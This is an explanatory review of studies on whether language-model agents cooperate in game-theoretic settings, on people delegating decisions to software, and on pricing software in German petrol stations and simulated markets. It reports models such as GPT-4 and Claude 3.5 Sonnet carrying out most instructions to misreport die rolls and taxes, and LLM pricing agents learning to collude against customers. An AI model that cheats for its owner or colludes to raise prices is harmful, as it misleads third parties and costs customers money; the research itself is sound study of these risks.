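Earlier studies had attributed language models' failure to cooperate to reasoning. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperated in only 16. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96 times and its reasoning version 3 times. Reasoning made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cooperated 100 times without it and 96 times with it.

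Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-30B and the version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning also defected in CoopEval. The instructions matter too. Li and Shirado gave the models no goal, whereas Tewolde and colleagues told them to maximize their points. The payoffs in the two Prisoner's Dilemmas were the same apart from scale, yet GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time in one and about half the time in the other. (The two teams may also have used different versions of GPT-4o.)

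### Reasoning models in repeated games

Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds of a public-goods game, without telling them how many rounds there would be. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of only o1. In mixed groups, o1 contributed less and earned more than its GPT-4o partners, and over time GPT-4o contributed less too.

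Although o1 agents earned more than their partners, a developer would not necessarily earn more by deploying o1 instead of a cooperative agent. Each o1 agent lowers what the others contribute, and its owner shares in that loss.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of the same model played a game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose whether to join a group whose members could enforce cooperation by rewarding and punishing one another, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally within each group. Each agent would have earned 52 tokens a round if all had cooperated fully, and 40 if none had contributed.

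| Model | Type | Average contribution | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, low setting | Reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | Reasoning | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 39.8 |

These self-play results suggest that a developer whose agent will mostly meet its own copies should prefer Llama or GPT-4o to o1-mini, but they don't show what o1-mini would earn among Llama agents. The cooperative models also relied almost entirely on rewards, whereas people in the experiment that inspired this one punished more often than they rewarded. An exploiter in a group of such models might therefore face little punishment.

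### Changing the rules so that cooperation pays

CoopEval's main test kept the models and games the same and changed the rules around them. Tewolde and colleagues compared four mechanisms.

With repetition, the same agents meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see what happened in the last three rounds. With reputation, agents get new partners every round but can see how those partners behaved before. A fuller version of reputation also shows them the records of their partners' earlier partners.

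Mediation lets an agent delegate its decision to a third party whose plan is public. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. An agent that delegates then gets a payoff of 2 if the other agent also delegates, and at least 1, its security level, otherwise. It can therefore cooperate with willing partners without risking a payoff below its security level.

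With contracts, agents agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a defector must pay a cooperating partner 2, an agent gets 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, whatever the partner does.

The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one and voted for the proposals it approved of, and they all then played under the winner.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, mediation or contracts let the players reach that outcome's payoffs in equilibrium. The same holds for repetition and the fuller version of reputation if future rounds are likely enough. But defecting every time is still an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't predict what the models will do.

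In practice the results varied widely:

| Mechanism | Average score, all models equally common | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes closest to the developers' game. Tewolde and colleagues started with all six models equally common. Over 1,000 steps, models that earned more than average became more common and the others became rarer. Without a mechanism, this process drove out GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it drove out the models that failed to cooperate reliably, and the remaining population cooperated almost all the time.

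The repetition result best supports the third step of the argument, because repetition needs no mediator or enforceable contract. Self-interested users who copied whatever earned the most would end up with agents that cooperate. However, they could choose from only six general-purpose models, none of which was built to exploit the others.

Contracts did best in the mixed population but didn't benefit all models equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. No outcome in these games has a larger total payoff than full cooperation, which scores 1, so Gemini's higher score means it gained at its partners' expense. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, a problem that mostly disappeared once selection had made the occasional defectors rarer.

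### When partners change

Cooperation fell sharply when agents met a new partner every round, even though they could see that partner's record. Models defected 80–100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so agents gained very little from a good reputation.

Giving the models more information led to worse results. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the models find some mechanisms easier to understand than others. A contract states how the payoffs change, whereas a history needs interpretation. An agent that defected last week may have been cheating or punishing a cheat, and the models had no shared rule for telling these apart. This is another form of the problem of cooperation styles, since a record of past behaviour helps only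 if agents agree on what counts as good behaviour.

The proposals for mediators and contracts offer some evidence on whether agents can reach such an agreement themselves. In most of the games, at least one proposal won the approval of every agent 70–90% of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. But these games have one obvious cooperative outcome that treats both sides alike. Two agents that each wanted a different depot might find it much harder to agree on a proposal.

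Tewolde warns that CoopEval tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, so the ranking could change. A reputation system with an explicit social norm might do much better. The research agenda also includes testing whether mechanisms help agents collude, and whether weaker agents can cooperate without stronger ones exploiting them. Tewolde proposes publishing a "mechanism card" for each mechanism, with its requirements, guarantees, test results and known safety failures.

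### Cooperating with similar agents

Many deployed agents run on the same few models, which may give them another reason to cooperate. If two agents nearly always make the same decision, either one that cooperates may expect the other to cooperate too. This reasoning is controversial because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) calculated how likely the other agent must be to make the same change of plan for cooperation to be stable. Call this probability b. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperating agents get 2 each. An agent that considers defecting expects 1 if the other also switches and 3 if it doesn't, which averages to 3 − 2b. Cooperation is therefore stable if b is at least one half. If b is above one half, mutual defection is unstable, because an agent expects 2b from switching to cooperation,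 which is more than the 1 it gets from mutual defection.

They then told nine models how similar they were to their partner, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the shift to cooperation complete by 60–80%. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven of ten trials, and never cooperated above that level. GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

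The source of the score had little effect on the models' behavior. Of five models tested further, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly disregarded scores supposedly based on coin tosses or die rolls, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score was 100%.

Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to existing tests. When the score measured agreement on moral questions, the models averaged 1.73 points, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. When it measured agreement on a very hard academic exam, where their answers differed much more, they averaged 1.02. When the models instead judged their own similarity after reading each other's exam answers and explanations, they rated it much higher and averaged 1.62.

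Similarity scores can work about as well as mediation or contracts, but they don't protect a cooperating agent from a partner that defects. A model that cooperates because of a high score gets 0 if its partner is GPT-5.4 Mini, which defects anyway and gets 3. A self-interested developer would therefore want an agent that looks similar to others but still defects. Kundu and colleagues warn against relying on scores that nobody can verify.

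### Models that write strategies

In other studies, models write a complete strategy before the game starts. This setup is closer to the developer's choice, because the developer can read and test the strategy before deploying it.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma. ChatGPT-4o then turned the strategies into code. One kind of prompt described the game directly, a second also had the model criticize and revise its strategy, and a third disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models.

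Mutual cooperation pays 3 a round in this version and mutual defection 1. A lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. The table gives the first strategy's average payoff per round for some of the models and prompts:

| Model and prompt | Aggressive against aggressive | Cooperative against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, direct | 1.81 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 3.00 |
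| ChatGPT-4o, revised | 2.20 | 2.53 | 2.57 | 2.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 1.00 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 2.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, disguised | 1.29 | 0.99 | 1.80 | 2.57 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, direct | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 3.00 |

Against a cooperative rival, the cooperative strategy earned more for its own side than the aggressive one did, with every model and prompt in both studies. Against an aggressive rival, it also earned more in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt that Zúñiga Bolívar tested. In the other three, the developers' game was a Stag Hunt, in which each side does best by matching its rival. With ChatGPT-4o and the direct prompt, for example, a developer does better on average by asking for a cooperative strategy if it expects more than about 22% of its rivals to do the same.

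These results fit the first two steps of the argument well. Most of the cooperative strategies in the 2025 study began by cooperating and then played something like tit-for-tat. When paired with each other, they usually earned close to 3, the payoff for full cooperation. The lowest average that cooperative strategies earned against aggressive ones in either study was 0.985, slightly below the security level of 1. This figure averages over many strategies and opponents, so it doesn't guarantee that any one strategy is safe.

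Both studies also simulated selection in populations of 12. The agents played one another, then a copy of one agent replaced another chosen at random. The more an agent earned, the more likely it was to be copied, in direct proportion. This continued until only one attitude was left. Each attitude started with the same number of agents, so aggressive agents would take over in one third of runs if attitude made no difference. Across both studies, they took over in 2–27% of runs in which agents always made the moves they intended.

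Cooperation was less secure when the researchers reversed 10% of all moves at random. Aggressive agents took over in 14–40% of runs that started from equal numbers. Zúñiga Bolívar also ran this noisy version with eight aggressive agents out of 12 at the start, and they took over in 52–77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance. A strategy that earns a good payoff among cooperators benefits little if it rarely meets any, and accidental defections make it harder to tell who is cheating.

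The aggressive strategies may also have been easy to beat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet in particular wrote them poorly, and asking a model to revise an aggressive strategy usually made it more profitable, largely because the revised version cooperated more. Nobody searched for the best possible exploiter, so the studies show what a developer gets by asking a model to be aggressive, which may be much less than a determined developer could achieve.

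### Matches between vendors' models

The strategies in those tournaments played only against other strategies written by the same model. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven evolutionary tournaments, most of which also included classic strategies. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round from 10% to 75%. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, Google's models were more aggressive and OpenAI's more cooperative, which matches the pattern in the newer strategy-writing experiment.

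Such rankings may not last. Zúñiga Bolívar also describes an earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could help others and gain a reputation for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated most in that study, and OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated least. A developer can't safely assume that a vendor's next model will behave like its last one, or that a model will behave the same way in a different game.

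CoopEval had models from different vendors play one another. When the games were repeated, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored highest, at 0.65, and GPT-4o scored lowest, at 0.50. GPT-4o did poorly more because it was unreliable than because it was generous. It sometimes recognized the best move and then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

### Larger groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found much less encouraging results in groups. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write thousands of strategies, some with instructions to be selfish and others to serve the group. They then simulated 512 users, each with a model and one of the two instructions. After every set of games, users compared results with a randomly chosen user and were more likely to copy that user's choice if it had earned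 more.

The three games were a public-goods game, a collective-risk game in which everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute, and a game about harvesting a shared resource without exhausting it. The results after about 2,000 rounds of copying were as follows, where 0% is the lowest possible total payoff and 100% the highest:

| Game | Cooperative users, groups of 4 | Total payoff, groups of 4 | Cooperative users, groups of 64 | Total payoff, groups of 64 |
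|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public-goods game, a contribution costs 1 and returns 2 to the group. The contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The agents saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they couldn't single out a free-rider for punishment. An agent that stopped cooperating in response to free-riding would hurt the cooperators as well.

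Small groups did better partly because some of them consisted entirely of cooperative agents, which earned enough for other users to copy them. Groups of 64 are rarely all cooperative. Selection for individual payoff therefore favours selfish agents in large anonymous groups, and the argument that self-interested developers would deploy cooperative agents fails there without something like reputations or a way to exclude free-riders.

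The exact percentages depend on how strongly users respond to differences in payoff, but larger groups did worse at every strength Willis and colleagues tried. Their simulated users could switch freely and cared only about payoffs, so selfish agents might spread more slowly in reality.

### Training models to cooperate

Developers can also change the model itself. Tewolde and colleagues mention giving it a prosocial persona in its instructions and fine-tuning it to make moral decisions. Both approaches depend on developers being willing to give up some payoff. GPT-4o's losses in single-round games illustrate why a self-interested developer might refuse.

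The language models that Piche and colleagues trained with Advantage Alignment fit the argument better, because they cooperated with one another and still resisted exploitation. A developer has a selfish reason to want such a model, at least in the two-player games used in the study. It is harder to say how much the model would earn in a wide range of games against the ordinary models that rivals deploy. CoopEval could test this, but Tewolde and colleagues left fine-tuned agents to future work.

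### From games to deployed agents

Comparisons that change only the rules probably provide the most useful evidence here about deployed agents. The same models went from almost no cooperation to achieving 80% of the possible gains from cooperation when they could sign contracts, and a change this large seems unlikely to depend on the exact wording of a prompt. The absolute numbers are much less dependable. Some models in the similarity experiment cooperated significantly less when the score measured their differences instead of what they had in common. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academic researchers, but agreed when the scenario was about commercial engineering.

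The games are also very familiar to the models. Models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is partly because the game appears so often in training data. When Willis and colleagues disguised it as a negotiation, the models usually still recognized the structure and applied standard strategies. Two delivery agents arguing over late parcels would have to work out the structure of their dispute for themselves.

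No real money was at stake in any of these experiments, and an agent that cheated faced no angry customers or lawsuits. Real consequences could make agents more cooperative, but larger gains could also give developers a reason to build better exploiters than any tested. The models are also changing quickly. GPT-6 Astra, which coordinated well with other programs in Yokai, is newer than any model in these tournaments.

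Many of the tasks that agents share at work aren't social dilemmas. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) point out in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* that an agent gives up almost nothing by sharing documentation or unblocking a teammate. How an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore be a poor predictor of how helpful it is on such tasks.

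## What people and firms choose when agents act for them

In other experiments, volunteers let software make decisions for them, usually with real money at stake. The best records of what firms choose come from pricing software.

### Deciding in advance

*Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2019) describes a series of experiments by Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch, with 1,225 volunteers, on what people choose when machines act for them. In the first, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 Americans played a Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of four. Each decided ten times whether to turn on the air conditioning in a simulated car, which was comfortable but wasted energy. Half decided on the spot and half programmed the car beforehand. Those who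 programmed it left the air conditioning off significantly more often.

Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that the second experiment suggested short-term rewards mattered less to people who were programming. The same effect appeared in later experiments when people could change the program between rounds, and whether or not the other players cooperated.

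The software itself may not make the difference. In another study by de Melo, people behaved just as fairly when they stated in advance what they would do in every situation, without any mention of an agent. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) reports that result and tests delegation in a different game. Six players start with 40 units of money each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses it all.

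Some participants played for themselves. Others chose one of five ready-made agents before the game, or set an agent's rules themselves, and could not intervene afterwards.

| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 8 |
| Six ready-made agents | 15 | 13 |
| Six customized agents | 8 | 7 |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues think delegation helps because it commits people to a plan. A player who feels betrayed may stop contributing, whereas an agent carries on. But there were few groups, and even with the two kinds of all-agent group combined, a lead this large over the human groups would arise by chance about one time in six.

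About 41% of the agents that people customized gave more when the others gave less. Only about 10% rewarded contributions with contributions, as tit-for-tat does. An agent that makes up for other people's shortfalls helps the group reach its target, but it also gives them a reason to contribute less.

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version with 460 people in 115 groups of four. The target was 80 and the risk of losing everything was 50%. When players could give 0, 2 or 4 per round, delegating groups contributed more, almost 92 on average, but did not succeed significantly more often. Much of the extra money was therefore wasted. When players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target, and delegating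 groups did significantly worse. People can adjust their contributions as the total approaches the target, which is hard to program in advance.

Together, these experiments are reasonable evidence that people choose fairly cooperative agents when they have to decide early, but weaker evidence that groups end up better off as a result.

### Leaving the details to the agent

Owners often set a goal and let the agent decide how to achieve it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that delegating this way makes cheating much more common. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported. Reporting these rolls honestly paid 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes paid 60.

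In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had software do it. In the second, which had 801 participants, people could decline to use the software, and about half did. The results were almost the same:

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the software what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the software | about 50% |
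| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The last figure somewhat exaggerates the change, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating. But the main findings held when the researchers measured the size of the false reports instead. Köbis and colleagues argue that turning a dial towards profit makes cheating feel less wrong, because the person never has to tell the software to lie.

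In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did so about as often with human agents as with machines. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of requests to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. In a fourth study, about declaring income for tax, the models complied about 60% of the time. Human agents complied with only about 25–40% of requests to cheat across the two tasks, even though the researchers paid them to follow instructions. A developer who wants an exploitative agent may therefore no longer need to find a person willing to do the work.

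Delegation made people more cooperative in some experiments and less honest in others, and much of the difference probably comes from who loses money when an agent acts selfishly. In the common-fund game, a selfish agent could cost its owner everything. Players who each contribute half their money keep 20, while players who contribute nothing face a 90% risk of losing everything and can expect to keep only 4. In the die-rolling game, cheating cost the other participants nothing, and in the tax game the loss fell on the Red Cross.

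The instructions also differed. People who customized an agent for the common fund had to say exactly what it would do and could not just tell it to maximize profit. This can't be the whole explanation, because honesty fell from 95% to 75% even when people wrote explicit rules for the die rolls. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) still list the effect of delegation on cooperation and honesty as an open question.

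The third step of the argument requires owners to prefer a cooperative agent. These experiments suggest that they are most likely to do so when the other players can penalize selfishness, and least likely when those it harms are not players in the game.

### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

A driverless car may one day have to choose between saving its passenger and saving a group of pedestrians. In six online surveys, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked Americans what such a car should do and which car they would buy (*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, 2015).

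In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the third, 259 people imagined riding in the car with someone else, such as a family member, and rated how likely they would be to buy it. The median was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that minimized deaths. People in the fourth survey were happy for others to have cars that minimized deaths but were less keen to buy one themselves.

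This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between owners. If everyone's car minimized deaths, everyone would be safer on average. But an owner's choice of car affects their own safety mainly when they are riding in it, so each owner is better off with a car that protects them, whatever other people buy. Repetition is unlikely to help, because the people in a crash will probably never meet again, and a passenger who is sacrificed can't benefit from anyone's later cooperation.

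Participants also disliked the idea of a law requiring every car to minimize deaths. In the sixth survey, their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars. However, participants were responding to imaginary cases, not buying a car, and the researchers did not expect these attitudes to be permanent.

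Automation can also interfere with cooperation between drivers. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* reports a study in which 150 pairs of people drove robotic cars remotely and had to get past each other. Automatic braking made people more willing to give way. But with automatic steering, pairs never developed a habit of returning the favour, according to Sony CSL, a research laboratory. People may find it hard to feel they owe another driver anything when that driver's car swerved automatically.

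### Agents that trade for their owners

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let agents buy and sell its employees' belongings, a trial it describes in *Project Deal* (2026). An AI model interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated for a week without consulting its owner. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

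Anthropic also ran three copies of the market that did not lead to real exchanges. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. This made it possible to compare the benefit of a more capable agent with the benefit of a tougher one:

| | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (not significant) | +5.2 points (not significant) |
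| Price received by the seller | +$2.68 | about +$1 after allowing for higher asking prices (not significant) |
| Price paid by the buyer | −$2.45 | +$0.56 (not significant) |

People whose agent was Opus, the more capable model, got prices about $2.50 better than people whose agent was Haiku, which matters because the median price was only $12. They also completed about two more deals each. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

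Owners who asked for tough bargaining did not clearly gain from it, which is mildly encouraging for the argument. But the trial was too small to rule out a benefit, such as aggressive buyers saving $3 per item. The owners were also colleagues who had volunteered, and some wanted to seem nice, so companies negotiating large contracts may behave differently. Anthropic notes that another study, by Imas, Lee and Misra, did find that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents do.

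People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice, and rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. This is a problem for any prediction that good agents will spread because they earn more, since selection of the kind simulated in CoopEval works only if owners can tell when an agent has done well.

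Companies already use AI agents to deal with outsiders. Pactum's software negotiates with Walmart's suppliers and closes deals in days instead of weeks or months, according to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. People usually cooperate less with machines than with each other. The paper found that language-model agents overcame this reluctance when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. A developer whose agent deals with people therefore has some self-interested reason to make it fair.

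### Petrol stations with pricing software

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) studied the software's effects using the prices of every station in the country from 2016 to 2018.

No public record showed which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in three kinds of behaviour:

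- how many times a day a station changed its price
- how large the changes were
- how quickly it responded to a rival's change

They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks. About 30% of stations met the test, and most of the changes came in mid-2017, when the software was spreading.

Stations that adopt the software may also differ in other ways, such as having better managers. To isolate its effect, Assad and colleagues used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted it. A brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, and its decision shouldn't depend on conditions at any one of them.

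On average, adoption raised a station's margin, the difference between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 9%. The effect depended on competition. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change, which suggests that the gain did not come simply from better forecasts of demand. In areas with two stations, the results were as follows:

| Stations that adopted | Change in average margin |
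|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | +3.2 cents a litre, or about 38% |

In the published version (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), margins in areas with three stations also rose only if all three adopted.

The likely explanation is that high prices last only if neither station gains by undercutting the other. When both stations had pricing software, each became more likely to match a price cut immediately, so a station that lowered its price would win extra customers only briefly. When only one had the software, the other could still undercut it or respond slowly to its price cuts. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted the software, which suggests that it had to learn not to undercut.

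The evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred adoption and could not inspect the programs. But several explanations that don't involve competition don't easily account for both the delay and the need for two adopters.

Station owners face a choice like the earlier one between tit-for-tat and a permanent defector. Adopting the software makes no difference to an owner's average margins if the rival hasn't adopted it, and raises them by 38% if the rival has. An owner therefore has a selfish reason to adopt, as the third step predicts. Where both stations adopted the software, customers paid about 4 cents more per litre, or about €2 more for a 50-litre tank.

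### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers that repeatedly set prices using Q-learning. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that the sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price, although no one had planned this. They punished a price cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually raised them again over several rounds.

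Some economists doubted that this would happen in practice, because the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them. Language models avoid both problems, according to Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4 in the same kind of simulated market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make, and customers buy from either seller or not at all. With 100 potential customers, the paper's demand formula gives these results for a single round:

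| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 71.5 |
| First charges 1.92, second charges 1.47 | 11.8 | 36.8 | 59.0 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 32.7 |

Customers' gain is the difference between what the products are worth to them and what they pay. At the competitive price of 1.47, neither seller gains by changing its price alone. A price of 1.92 maximizes the sellers' combined profit. The sellers face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means charging the higher price.

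Fish and colleagues told each agent to maximize long-run profit, without suggesting that it collude. The agents had no way to communicate or to know that their competitor was also a program. The researchers ran 21 matches of 300 rounds with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated that profit was the main goal, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to the maximum.

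The agents' written plans help explain why. Agents given the first prompt wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their decisions, the researchers returned to earlier points in the matches and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices over several rounds, as the Q-learning sellers had.

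These results held with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and when the two sellers used different kinds of agent. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model sellers that traded in several goods colluded in a different way, by dividing the market between them.

These simulations use markets with few sellers, while real markets also have new competitors and customers who shop around. But together with the German data, the simulations suggest that pricing agents may collude in real markets too.

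### Counting the customers

In the simulated market, raising the price from the competitive level to the high one earns the two sellers about 23 more together and costs their customers about 39. Welfare falls even though the sellers' agents cooperate, which contradicts the fourth step of the argument. A risk-capital agent would be well suited to colluding here, and customers would lose more the better it worked.

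One reply is that welfare has to include everyone affected, so agents that keep prices high aren't cooperating in the relevant sense. This makes the fourth step hold but undermines the third. An agent that gave everyone's gains equal weight would charge exactly what the product cost to make. Its owner would earn no profit, and no self-interested seller would choose it, so someone other than the sellers has to protect the customers.

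Competition authorities are the obvious candidates, and they have some of the information they need. German fuel stations must report every price change to the national competition authority in real time. But Assad and colleagues point out that authorities spend much of their effort pursuing individual cartels, and pricing software may raise prices without any conspiracy.

Regulating the instructions would also be difficult. A harmless-looking instruction to focus on long-run profit raised prices more than the other prompt did. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, reminding models to be honest usually did little, while explicitly forbidding them to misreport die rolls worked much better. A similar ban on collusion would be harder to write because a high price is not wrong in itself.

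Authorities could still hold companies responsible for what their agents do. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department as saying in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A company that has to explain its prices would have reason to test its agents against other agents before deploying them.

Enforcement may also make beneficial cooperation harder. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that advises companies not to disclose anything about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could treat the disclosure as collusion. Agents that cooperate by reading each other's code need this kind of disclosure. Two delivery companies that wanted their agents to share vans would have to show that they weren't also using the agents to fix prices.
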